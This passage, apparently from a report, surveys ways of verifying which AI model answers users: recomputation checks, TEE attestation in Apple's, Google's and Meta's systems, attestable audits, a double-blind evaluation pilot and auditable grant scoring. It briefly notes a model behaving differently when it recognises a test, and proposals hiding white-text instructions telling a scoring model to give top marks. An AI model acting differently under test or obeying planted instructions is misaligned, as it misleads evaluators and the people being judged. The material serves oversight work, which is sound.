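1. The provider publishes a hash of the model's weights in advance.
2. While answering a request, it saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends their hashes to the customer.
3. Later, the customer picks one or more blocks.
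4. The TEE loads the weights and saved numbers for each chosen block and checks them against the hashes. It then recomputes the block's output and compares it with the saved output, allowing for small rounding differences.

Each block's output is the next block's input, so the checks form a chain from the customer's request to the answer. A provider that tampers with a block doesn't know whether the customer will check it. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the provider tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten, which gives about a 65% chance of detection. Replacing the entire model is easier to detect because it affects every block.

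Saving and hashing the numbers made Llama 3.1 8B 4% to 14% slower and Qwen3-14B 7% to 15% slower, depending on block size. Each request needed 0.84 to 3.75 megabytes of storage, and each check took 6 to 27 seconds. Larger blocks reduced the slowdown and storage but took longer to check. The test requests took only about a third of a second to process, so the figures for a long chatbot answer could be quite different.

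Numerical precision is a bigger obstacle. With 16-bit numbers, an honest provider's rounding differences were often as large as the changes a dishonest provider would need to alter an answer. Jin and colleagues note that a provider would rarely have time to calculate those changes while a customer waits, but they don't want to rely on this. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and they regard 32-bit precision as the minimum for checking answers. Their default setting was 16-bit, so the slowdowns above apparently don't account for the extra memory and computing that 32-bit numbers require.

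### What the record must contain

A random sample is informative only if the record contains every answer that reached a user, exactly as the user received it. A verifier cannot draw an answer that is missing from the record. Rinberg and colleagues also warn about false entries. If the record shows what the audited model would have written but the user received something else, every check will still pass.

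In their design, all data leaving the data centre must therefore pass through the recording server, which blocks any answer that does not belong to a recorded request. They assume that this server is honest and that only the machines running the model are compromised. This assumption is reasonable for a provider worried about intruders, but less so for a user who distrusts the provider, since the same company normally runs both the server and the machines.

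Receipts would let users check the record themselves. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider sends each user a commitment to the logits along with the answer. The provider stores about one kilobyte per token and can delete this data after a set period if the user has not asked for an audit. AFTUNE's hashes also go to the customer, and the provider can sign them. A user with a signed receipt can show that the provider committed to particular data for that request. But a receipt protects an answer only if the user keeps the receipt and asks for a check.

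Each entry must also include everything that affected the answer. TOPLOC rejected answers generated with a hidden system prompt because the verifier did not have that prompt. An honest provider that left its system prompt out of the record would fail the check for the same reason. Some services generate text faster by having a small model propose tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. Karvonen and colleagues explain that the provider may then have to record how it arrived at each token, and they have not tested their method on such services. Even with a complete entry, a successful rerun shows only that the answer came from the recorded configuration. Someone still has to check that this configuration matches the one the auditor examined.

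Once the record is complete, the sample can be small. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of answers are bad, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of answers. If the verifier needs at least 100 bad answers to be sure of a problem, the sample rises to 12,460. Subtle substitutions may require the larger sample, because a single answer from a quantized copy can look almost the same as a genuine one.

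### Who can be the verifier

For an open model, anyone with suitable hardware can rerun their own requests. To check ordinary answers with Token-DiFR, they also need a provider that lets customers set the seed and discloses how it draws tokens. Ong and colleagues imagine providers of open models checking one another. Each would be paid for answers that pass and penalized for answers that fail, but the provider doing the checking would see other people's prompts.

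For a closed model, the provider is the easiest choice to recompute the answers. Its checks could catch faults like those that affected Claude in 2025, but outsiders would still have to trust the results it reports. An outside auditor would need both the secret weights and the users' conversations, so most users depend on an intermediary that they and the provider both trust.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest ways to make a verification server more trustworthy, such as cutting it off from most of the network, running it inside a TEE, or having independent teams run several such servers. To protect privacy, staff could count suspicious tokens under temporary pseudonyms and look more closely only when a count exceeds a limit. The server would still have to process the full text of every sampled conversation.

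With AFTUNE, the TEE is the intermediary. Customers check their own requests, which the provider has already seen, and the weights stay on the provider's premises. Customers have to trust the TEE's hardware, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees fail if somebody compromises it.

Pal and colleagues hide the prompt even from the provider by having it compute on encrypted text. The user looks up the logits that the genuine model gives for a few extra tokens, then inserts those tokens at random places in the prompt. The provider cannot tell which tokens were added, so a different model will almost certainly return the wrong logits for them. Nobody has to rerun the request, but a trusted party must first compute the list of correct logits, and the method assumes that the weights are public. Computing on encrypted text is also much slower than ordinary processing, and the check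 would often miss a provider that skipped a small part of the work.

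## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and attested servers

AFTUNE uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) to recheck pieces of an answer afterwards. A provider can instead run its whole service inside TEEs, so that the hardware reports which software is running before a user sends anything. Since 2024 Apple has done this for AI features that need a larger model than a phone or laptop can run. Google and WhatsApp have built similar systems.

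All three companies wanted to keep users' data private, not to prove which model answers. But the two aims overlap. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that users have no reason to believe a privacy promise unless they also know the promised code is running unaltered.

### How remote attestation works

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant runs on such a server, and the app on a customer's phone is about to send it a question. Remote attestation takes five steps:

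1. The server measures its software as it starts. Code built permanently into the processor loads the next program and hashes it before running it. That program does the same to the one after it, up to the software that runs the model.
2. The chip puts the result in a report and signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The phone makes sure that the report is new. It sends a random number, called a challenge, and the chip includes the number in what it signs. Otherwise the operator could record a report from an honest server and replay it from a different one.
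4. The phone compares the measurement with a published list of reference values.
5. If the measurement is on the list, the phone encrypts the question so that only that server can read it. If not, the phone sends nothing.

The chip collects the hashes in a special register. Each new program changes the register's value from R to H(R ‖ H(program)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. The final value therefore depends on every program and the order in which they started. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to an arbitrary value, so an altered operating system cannot erase its own hash after it starts.

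The signature is useful only if the phone can verify that the signing key belongs to a real chip. The chip's maker puts a secret key into each chip and issues certificates that link that key to the one that signs reports. The report also has to show that the phone is talking to the TEE itself because, as ACM Queue explains, the server could otherwise be a software imitation of one. The report can therefore include a public key whose private half stays inside the TEE, and the phone uses that public key in the fifth step. The attestations that Apple builds into its own phones and computers also contain hashes of the start-up software, a key attested by the chip, and a freshness code.

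Ruiloba Portilla distinguishes remote attestation from secure boot, in which a device starts only software that its maker has signed. Attestation needs a private key in every chip, and anyone who extracts one can forge reports. Secure boot avoids this risk because the device needs only the maker's public key. But secure boot alone would not help the pharmacy's customer, because the device would run any version the maker has signed, whether or not an auditor has seen it.

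Large AI models also run on GPUs, which need protection. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has its own key and produces its own report, which software on the main processor can attach to the main report. The two chips encrypt the data they send each other. According to Gloria Z, the most advanced models are too large for a single TEE, so a user may depend on a group of TEEs.

Attestation describes what the TEE loaded at launch. The serving software can load the weights later from a data file on disk. If nothing hashes that file, two servers with different weights will produce the same measurement. The software can prevent this by hashing the weights and rejecting any file whose hash does not match a value in the measured code.

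The model may also run outside the TEE. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs an AI agent in a TEE on Amazon's cloud and confirms that it is the right program. But the agent gets its answers from Anthropic's API, which the attestation does not cover.

### Whom the user has to trust

Attestation replaces trust in the operator's word with trust in several other parties:

| Who | What the user relies on them to do |
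|---|---|
| Chip makers, often one for the processor and one for the GPU | Design TEEs that really isolate data, keep the signing keys secret and certify only genuine chips |
| Hardware suppliers and data centre staff | Leave the machines physically intact |
| Authors of the measured software | Avoid flaws and backdoors |
| Whoever compiles the software | Build it from the source code that reviewers read |
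| Whoever publishes the reference values | List only software that deserves to be there |
| Keeper of the transparency log | Show everybody the same list |
| Maker of the user's app | Carry out the comparison and stop if it fails |

The flaw in Election Systems & Software's hash checker showed why the last of these matters.

Flaws in the listed software are harder to rule out. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) explains that attestation shows the intended software runs on the intended TEE, but not that the software is free of vulnerabilities or backdoors. According to the paper, attestation is sufficient on its own only if users build and install all the software themselves and the hardware is correct and open to review. Almost no chatbot user could do that, so users depend on researchers to examine the software and notice if the provider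 lists something bad.

### How Private Cloud Compute works

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (June 2024) describes PCC, the system that handles the more demanding requests from Apple's AI features. The servers have to read a request to answer it, so Apple could not use end-to-end encryption as it does with messages. Trail of Bits, a security company, called Apple's design exceptional and agreed in *PCC* (2024) that computing on encrypted data does not yet scale to large language models.

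PCC originally ran only on servers with Apple's own chips and a cut-down version of the iPhone's operating system. The servers run only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add code while they are running. Apple also left out remote login tools and general-purpose logging. These restrictions make the hash taken at start-up more informative, because it would quickly go out of date if an operator could log in and change the software.

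Apple keeps a public transparency log of the measurements (hashes) of all code that runs on PCC. It also promises to publish the software, including the operating system and applications, within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if an update comes out. Outsiders may therefore have to wait up to three months to inspect software that is already handling requests and check that it matches the logged hash.

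When a user's device has a request to send, Apple's load balancer (the system that spreads work across servers) offers it a small set of servers. The device checks each server's certificate and attestation, then encrypts the request only for servers whose measurements match a release in the log. A server running unlisted software cannot decrypt the request, which gives the user much stronger assurance than a hash printed under an answer.

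PCC also makes it hard to treat selected users differently. A relay run by another company hides the device's IP address, and the load balancer sees no information that identifies the user. Apple did this so that an attacker could not steer one person's requests to a compromised server. The same design would make it harder for a provider to send auditors to one server and the public to another.

### What outside researchers can check

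In October 2024 Apple opened its research tools to everyone. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual research environment that runs the PCC software on an ordinary Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can list the releases, check that the log is consistent, and download, run and modify the software for each release. Apple also released the source code of some important components, including the one that builds and checks attestations. It offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code on a server, and up to $1 million for the most serious attacks on users' requests.

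These tools don't show whether the running software was built from the published source code. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apple has not published all of the source code and that PCC has no reproducible builds. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the source code and get exactly the file that the provider runs. Without one, researchers have to work out what the software does by analyzing the compiled program, which is slow.

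Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that iPhones and Macs use the PCC protocol. They also found that the servers were skipping a check on users' access tokens. The check is in the published source code but appeared to be switched off. The lapse concerned access to the service, not the model, but it shows that reading the source code may not reveal how a server is set up.

Another objection is that Apple makes the chips, runs the service, writes the software, publishes the reference values and makes the phone that checks them. *OpenPcc* (2026) calls PCC's guarantees questionable for this reason. Apple's answer in 2024 was partly procedural. It photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the server, and an outside observer monitors the checks in the data centre. Outsiders can find a bad release in the log, but they have no independent way to confirm that the reports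 from Apple's chips are accurate.

In June 2026 Apple began to spread this trust across more companies. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, some requests now go to machines in Google's data centres that have Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation depends on at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only log of all the Google hardware in the system. Faking an attestation should therefore take more than one dishonest or compromised chip maker. Apple still chooses the software, since its devices accept only software it has approved. Apple said at the launch that it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

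### What users learn about the model

It is unclear from Apple's announcements whether the log covers the model's weights. In 2024 Apple committed to publishing measurements of "all code", and the software images it promised contain the operating system, applications and other executable programs. Weights are data, not executable code. Apple's only statement about them is that code and "model assets" have the same integrity protection as the Signed System Volume, the sealed part of a Mac's disk that holds the operating system.

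That protection should stop an intruder from altering the weights on a server, but it does not stop Apple from signing and installing a different model. Users could detect the change only if the attestation or the log included the weights' hash. Researchers also cannot check by running the model on their own computers, because Apple supplies the virtual research environment with what it calls demonstration models.

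Settings raise a similar question. Apple's security guide lists "runtime-configurable properties" and "cloud-distributed assets" in its 2026 table of contents, as recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. Apple uses these to manage how a server behaves between restarts. An auditor would need to know which of them can change the model's answers, and whether the attestation reveals them.

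Users themselves learn little, although they can open a report on their device about the requests it sent and the software that handled them. Dittmar and colleagues found that the system decides, without notifying the user, whether to use PCC. The device identifies the model by name in each request, so the user depends on that name always referring to the same weights.

Dittmar and colleagues had to query the model to learn more about it. Between December 2025 and early March 2026, they ran large benchmarks through PCC and repeated selected requests to see whether the model had changed. The answers stayed the same, even though Apple's new model was announced in January. This is good evidence against an unannounced replacement during those months, though it does not rule out small changes.

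They also compared their scores with Apple's. When they gave the model five worked examples first, as Apple had in 2024, it scored noticeably lower on the MMLU exam than Apple had reported. When they let it reason step by step instead, its score fell between Apple's figures for 2024 and 2025. The researchers think differences in setup are the most likely explanation, but they could not rule out that Apple had tested a slightly different model from the one it serves. They could have checked this if Apple had published an attested hash of the weights with its benchmark scores.

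### Google's and WhatsApp's systems

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models on its own AI chips. At launch, outsiders had to rely mainly on an expert review. Google said in its technical brief that an external auditor had validated the design against strict privacy and security guidelines, and that it would add further transparency and attestation mechanisms to allow deeper independent checks.

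The security company NCC Group (2025) reported that its review included the source code of the frontend server that receives requests, the relay that hides users' internet addresses, and the transparency log, including its method for matching programs to entries. NCC Group also examined whether private data could escape through crash reports or administrators' access. None of those items would let a user determine which version of Gemini answered.

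The frontend server passes each request to a separate component that runs the model. If a user's device checks only the frontend, the device relies on the frontend's software to check the model server. This arrangement can be sound, but somebody has to examine both the frontend and the model server.

Meta's Private Processing handles AI requests from WhatsApp. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* describes a system that uses confidential virtual machines, which are TEEs large enough to hold a complete operating system, and NVIDIA's protected GPUs. The attestation covers the start-up process, and the app checks it against trust anchors, the keys or values it accepts as a starting point. Meta also has a transparency process for its software releases, under which a release can expire or Meta can revoke it. Expiry is also useful for audits because, without it, a server could keep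 running an old version with a known fault and still pass attestation.

| System | What the provider measures | What is public | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | All code on the server | Log, software images and some source code | Users' devices automatically, and any researcher with a suitable Mac |
| Private AI Compute, at launch | Server programs, matched to a log | Technical brief and NCC Group's report | Mainly the outside auditor, with wider checks planned |
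| Private Processing | Start-up process and released software | Whitepaper and the transparency process for releases | Users' apps automatically, and outside reviewers |

Apple offered outsiders more to inspect at launch than Google did. Both companies' central promises are that the server does not retain a request after answering it and that the company cannot connect the request to a person. These promises concern users' data, and a company could keep them while serving any model it liked.

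*Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, reports that Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system and rated eight findings as high severity. In each case, a server could reportedly pass attestation even though the measurement was incomplete. The same weakness would matter to someone checking a model's identity, because anything the measurement leaves out can change unnoticed.

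### The leading AI laboratories

The companies with the most advanced models have been slower to offer attested services. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* gives design principles for running a model so that the operator sees neither the user's data nor the weights. The service provider must cryptographically attest the running workload. AI chips can either have this protection built in or connect through a protected program on the main processor.

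The paper also covers model provisioning, the procedure for getting the weights into the protected environment. This is probably the most important step for an audit, since it is a natural point to check the weights' hash.

OpenAI has published its own white paper and said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, according to Miller (2026) in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, but this is not yet the default for ChatGPT users. Smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already sell attested access to models. Miller explains that an auditor can compare these services' attestations with hashes of public source code, which avoids part of the difficulty with Apple's compiled programs. Two of these providers were still breached in autumn 2026.

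In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use, relying on evidence from four vendors. For 15 of the mechanisms, a major provider already had the underlying technology in commercial production. Ansari stresses that this rating does not measure whether the technology is good enough for regulation. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, giving the same rating to five and a rating one step more cautious to the other two.

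The positive ratings also assume that the company running the model cooperates. Ansari's list of threats includes a company that subverts attestation or lies about which model it deployed, and no mechanism was adequate against a highly capable state in that position. Attestation could still seriously hinder an ordinary cost-cutting provider, because forging a report is much harder than changing a model's name.

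### What an audit would need

Connecting one of these systems to an audit would require a hash of the model's weights, either included in the attestation or enforced by code that the attestation covers. The system prompt, filters, router and sampling settings would need to be covered in the same way. If a router inside the attested software can send a request to an unattested model elsewhere, the user must still rely on the provider's word.

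The reference values would also have to come from the auditor. Currently, an iPhone accepts any release that Apple has approved and logged, and Apple can add one without anyone else's consent. An auditor could sign a list of the measurements it examined, and the phone could compare the server's measurements with that list. Some researchers also run the audit inside a TEE, so that the hardware attests to the test as well.

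Each software update would need a new review, because changing one line of the operating system produces a new measurement even if the model is the same. Unless the auditor reviewed each release quickly, users would have to choose between an outdated server and an unaudited one. Apple's current rule allows it up to 90 days to publish a release, which would be too long unless the auditor got the software earlier.

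Privacy also limits what anyone can check afterwards. PCC deletes each request once it has sent the answer, so the provider has no past requests for a verifier to sample and rerun. Users could keep their own copies of the question, the answer and the attestation. To prove to someone else that the answer was genuine, they would also need the server to sign all three together, since the attestation alone shows only what was running.

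People assessed by someone else's AI have the further difficulty that they can't check the attestation themselves. When an employer uses AI to assess a job applicant, the employer's software, not the applicant's phone, connects to the server and checks the attestation. The applicant would learn the result only if the employer passed on the signed report, either voluntarily or because a regulator required it.

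## Audits run inside sealed hardware

A phone that uses Private Cloud Compute accepts any software Apple has approved, whether or not an auditor has examined it. One way to involve an auditor is to run the audit inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which then signs a record of the model tested, the tests run and the results. If the server that answers the public also runs in a TEE, its report can identify the model it is running, and users can check whether that model matches the one in the audit record.

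*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the published design that comes closest to tying an audit to each answer. The design is meant for parties that have little trust in each other. The provider will not hand over its weights, the auditor will show its test questions to a regulator but not to the provider, and another company owns the computers.

### From the audit to the answer

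The design has three steps, each in a new TEE that shuts down afterwards. Each TEE runs a published software image, and the provider, auditor or user checks its attestation before sending it anything.

1. **Prepare.** The provider sends in the full model. The TEE makes a quantized copy, hashes both versions and returns the copy to the provider. It signs a statement that the model with the second hash is a quantized version of the model with the first, and publishes the statement in a transparency log. This step is optional. It exists because the TEE that runs the audit may have too little memory for the full model.
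2. **Audit.** The provider sends in the model, and the auditor sends in the test program and its questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area where neither side's code can tamper with the hashes. The test produces a single overall score. The TEE publishes the score in the log, with a signed statement that links it to the hash of the model and the hash of the test.
3. **Serve.** A new TEE downloads the earlier statements from the log and includes them in its own attestation. The provider loads the model, and the TEE shuts down if the model's hash is not the one in the statements. Otherwise it accepts a user's encrypted question. It sends back the answer and a signed statement that contains the model's hash, the question, the answer and the audit score.

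In the paper's pseudocode for the audit, the signed data contain only the two hashes, and the TEE publishes the score separately. But the text says the signature also covers the score, which is necessary for users to rely on the score.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant runs this way, and the hash of the audited weights begins with 7d3a. When a customer asks about a dose, the app receives the answer with a statement containing that hash and a score. The app then looks up the audit in the log to confirm that the model with that hash received that score. The customer doesn't have to trust the provider about the hash, because the chip signs it and the software that computed it is open to inspection.

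If the answer is dangerous, the customer can also take the signed statement to a regulator. It is evidence that a model with a good score gave this answer to this question, so the provider cannot easily claim that the customer invented it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that, after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could likewise prove in court that the model driving at the time had passed its audit. They add that the design catches honest mistakes, such as mixing up two audit results or deploying the wrong version.

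Users still see only the test's hash and one number, not its questions, so they must trust the auditor and the regulator to have chosen a meaningful test. Keeping the questions secret does prevent the provider from training its model on them.

The signed statement also covers settings less fully than weights. In the trial of the design, each benchmark had its own short system prompt and a temperature between 0.1 and 0.3. The statement that comes with an answer does not list the temperature separately, so the audit's setting carries over only if it is part of the measured software. A pharmacy that adds its own long instructions would be running the audited weights in a system the auditor had not tested.

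Everyone also has to trust the maker of the TEE. In the trial this was Amazon, which also owned the computers. The parties could repeat every step on TEEs from several makers and let each user decide which attestation to believe. This would make results harder to fake, but a single broken TEE would expose the weights and the test questions.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built the system on Amazon's TEE, AWS Nitro Enclaves, with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They stored its weights at 4 bits each to save memory. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam; XSum, which asks for short summaries; and ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, some of which try to provoke harmful answers. For comparison, they ran the same prompts on two ordinary servers and a GPU.

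| | TEE, 4 cores | Ordinary server, 4 cores | Ordinary server, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference (1 = identical) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
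| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure compares the GPU ($0.12) with the ordinary four-core server ($2.61). The TEE's price of $5.80 is about 48 times the GPU's. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 200-token answer would take almost two minutes, compared with one second on the GPU. These timings exclude copying the model into the TEE, which took up to two minutes and which the design requires for every new session.

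Little of this overhead comes from the isolation itself. With the same number of cores, the TEE was only 10% slower than an ordinary server. It cost about twice as much because it needs a larger machine, part of which has to stay outside the TEE. The rest of the overhead comes from this type of TEE being unable to use a GPU. Newer hardware can, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that a finished product could bring the overhead down to about five times.

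The TEE had no obvious effect on the scores either. All three 4-bit runs used the same model, but their MMLU results ranged from 48.6% to 52.6% because the software draws tokens at random. The paper attributes the GPU's higher score to its more precise weights and a different context size. Many of the small model's errors were replies in a format the scoring program could not read, and without those its accuracy in the TEE was 57.4%.

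### When one model stands in for another

The design's weakest point is its optional first step. The provider may have the quantized copy audited and then serve the full model, on the grounds that the copy's score is a good approximation. A customer would then receive an answer from the full model with an audit score measured on the quantized copy.

At least the difference is out in the open. The log contains both hashes, and the signed statement proves that the copy came from the full model through a known program. It doesn't prove that the two behave alike. That depends on experiments, and the paper's own are small. Outside the TEE, Schnabl and colleagues ran the three benchmarks on copies with 2, 4 and 8 bits per weight:

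- On MMLU, counting only readable replies, the 4-bit copy scored 56.2% and the 8-bit copy 57.5%. The 2-bit copy lost accuracy mostly because it gave more unreadable replies.
- For summaries, average similarity to the reference was 0.443 with 2 bits, 0.488 with 4 and 0.49 with 8.
- On ToxicChat, the copies gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers out of 500.

The last result might mean that even severe quantization hardly affects how often the model is toxic, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, but 500 prompts are too few to be confident. If a model gives 12 toxic answers to 500 prompts, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 4.1%. Two versions could differ by a percentage point or more, and a test of this size would easily miss the difference.

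Two models can also behave differently despite having equal averages, since each may give a dozen toxic answers but to different questions. Agreement on one kind of task is weak evidence of agreement on another, as the *CertClaim* experiments showed. To certify the full model based on its copy, an auditor would need to compare the two on the property being audited, with a much larger sample.

The simplest remedy is to serve users the same copy that the auditor tested, which the design allows. Their answers would be slightly worse, but the audit score would apply to the model that wrote them. A TEE with a GPU would remove the problem for a model this small, because the full version fits. Models too large for a single GPU would still need the first remedy, according to Schnabl and colleagues.

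The paper also mentions that the step could cover other late changes to a model, such as fine-tuning. That works if the auditor tests the fine-tuned version and the provider serves that version. Relying on an audit of the model before fine-tuning would be much harder to defend than relying on one done before quantization, because fine-tuning is meant to change how a model behaves.

### The double-blind pilot

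On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced an audit of one of its own commercial models inside a TEE. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the problem this audit addresses to an exam. A high score means little if the questions were in the model's training data. Evaluators therefore want to keep their questions from the developer, while developers want to keep their weights from the evaluators, and a double-blind evaluation allows both.

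Four organisations took part with Google:

- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, where Brundage works
- MLCommons, which publishes the safety benchmark AILuminate
- Singapore's AI Safety Institute
- OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that develops PySyft, the software that coordinated the work

In 2024, OpenMined rehearsed such an audit with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions, so neither side risked anything confidential. Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent transferring files, running the computation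 and delivering results. Participants asked for something like the padlock that web browsers show for a secure connection, so that they would not have to work through the technical details.

The 2026 pilot used assets that each side really wanted to protect. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, the evaluator gathers the questions and scoring code, and they agree to go ahead.
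2. One of them starts the TEE and pays for it. This party can switch the TEE off but has no other special powers.
3. Each party asks the TEE for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
5. Both upload their confidential files and code. They may black out parts of the code.
6. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves it.
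7. The TEE runs the evaluation and sends the results to whichever party they have agreed on.

The blacked-out code is the difficult part, because code that nobody else can read might copy the test questions and send them out of the TEE. To prevent this, a checking program confirms that the hidden code uses only operations from an agreed list. These are basic mathematical operations from public software libraries, such as adding two tables of numbers. Even a secret model is built from them, and they cannot send anything over a network. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code cannot leak the questions, without knowing what it computes.

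The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and it ran on one NVIDIA H100 GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed before, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's institute then ran its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be especially harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers to their prompts.

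This arrangement also makes it harder for a deceptive provider to tune its system to the checker's questions, the tactic Ristea and Mavroudis describe. But the model still sees the questions, so it could behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

### What the pilot found

Trask and colleagues report findings about the method but no scores, so the public still doesn't know how Gemini did on either set of prompts. They conclude that the legal agreements and code reviews people have to complete first have replaced computing as the main obstacle. For the computing, they cite an NVIDIA figure of less than 5% slowdown. Having to complete the agreements and reviews first is a serious limitation if an audit has to keep up with a model that changes every few weeks.

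They also describe three ways in which the pilot fell short of their own method. First, running Gemini using only operations from public libraries would have required a great deal of extra engineering, so some of the code was closed to inspection and the checking program could not verify it. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement. The assurance that this code did not leak any prompts rests partly on trust.

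Second, outsiders cannot rebuild the TEE's operating system and get the same file. Its source code is public, and outsiders have validated the process that compiles it, but each build uses private signing keys that only Google has.

The third shortcoming, and the most important for anyone who doubts the provider, is that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. In their general description of the method, Trask and colleagues say that cheating would require the cloud company and the chip maker to work together against the user. In the pilot, however, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and checked the evidence about what was running there. Half of the pilot report's 30 authors are also from Google, and the rest are from its partners. None of this suggests that anything went wrong, but it means that the evaluators were less independent of Google than the method is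 supposed to make them.

### Was it the Gemini that the public uses?

No published evidence shows that the tested model was the same as the public one. Google loaded the weights into the TEE at the start of the evaluation. Trask and colleagues give no hash of those weights and describe no comparison with the public service's weights or answers.

The name does not show which version was tested, because more than one version has had it. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* refers to a preview from June 2025, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) is dated 22 July 2025. The pilot took place more than a year later, after Google had released the newer model described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*. Many users of a "Flash-Lite" model may therefore have been getting answers from a different generation. Trask and colleagues also do not say whether the test included the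 system prompt or filters of any public product. Filters could greatly change the results for questions about weapons and self-harm.

Google had little obvious reason to substitute another model in a pilot whose scores it did not publish. The risk of substitution will matter more once developers use such scores in their advertising or to satisfy a regulator. Users caught Meta's special leaderboard version of Llama 4 Maverick by comparing its answers with those of the released model. They could not do that after a double-blind evaluation, because it keeps the questions and answers secret.

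An attested hash of the tested weights would be a first step, but it would help ordinary users only if the servers that answered them could attest to the same hash. Schnabl and colleagues include server attestation in their design, but have demonstrated the design only with a small open model on slow hardware. The pilot used a commercial model on a fast chip, but ended after the evaluation without attesting the servers that answer users.

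Model size is another obstacle to joining the two. Flash-Lite fitted on a single GPU, but the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues list clusters of protected GPUs with encrypted connections as future work. The organisers of the 2024 rehearsal had warned that such clusters might leak information about a model through the timing of messages between chips.

### People who are judged by the model

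In the designs above, a customer or an evaluator wants to check the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers researchers who apply to a public agency for grants. The agency uses a language model to score their proposals, and a panel of people makes the final decision. The applicants never deal with the model directly.

They also have an interest in deceiving it. An applicant who knew exactly how the model scored proposals could tailor a proposal to the model instead of to scientific merit. Some might even hide instructions in the file, such as white text on a white page telling the model to give the highest score. The agency therefore wants to keep the model and its scoring rules secret, but applicants want to know that the agency evaluated the proposal they actually sent with the model and rules it had announced.

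Bicakci suggests an "attested evaluation bundle", a signed record for every proposal. The agency first hashes the original file. It then converts the file to plain text with section headings, which removes hidden layers and comments, and hashes the result. If the software finds something that looks like an instruction to the model, it notes this in the record, so the agency cannot quietly delete part of a proposal.

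The model then runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which measures the weights, the scoring rules, the prompt template, the serving software and the important settings. This covers more of the system than a hash of the weights alone. The TEE checks the hash of the converted text, scores the proposal and signs a bundle before anything leaves the TEE. The bundle contains the hashes of both versions of the proposal, the measurements, the time, and the model's scores and its reasons for them.

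The agency also publishes a manifest, a signed list of the approved hashes, in a transparency log when it adopts its policy. This prevents it from later changing the scoring rules and claiming that the new ones were always in force.

Suppose an agency turns down an applicant, who suspects that it used last year's rules. The applicant goes to an appeal board, which obtains the bundle but doesn't see the weights. The board checks the chip's signature and compares the measurements with the manifest. If they match, the TEE loaded the approved model and rules. The board can also confirm that the evaluated file was the one the applicant submitted and that nobody changed the scores afterwards.

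Anyone who has the bundle, the manifest and the chip maker's certificates can make these checks. In Bicakci's description, however, the agency sends the bundle to the auditor and a score report to applicants, so applicants depend on a board with a legal right to the evidence. They are still better off than a job applicant whose employer can keep the attestation to itself.

The TEE's evidence does not cover the conversion to plain text, which happens before the proposal reaches the TEE, so the board has to check separately that the agency followed its own conversion rules. Bicakci acknowledges that no fixed set of rules will catch every hidden instruction. A proposal may also pass through several models, such as one that checks eligibility and another that assesses scientific merit, and the paper leaves open how to link the evidence from one stage to the next.

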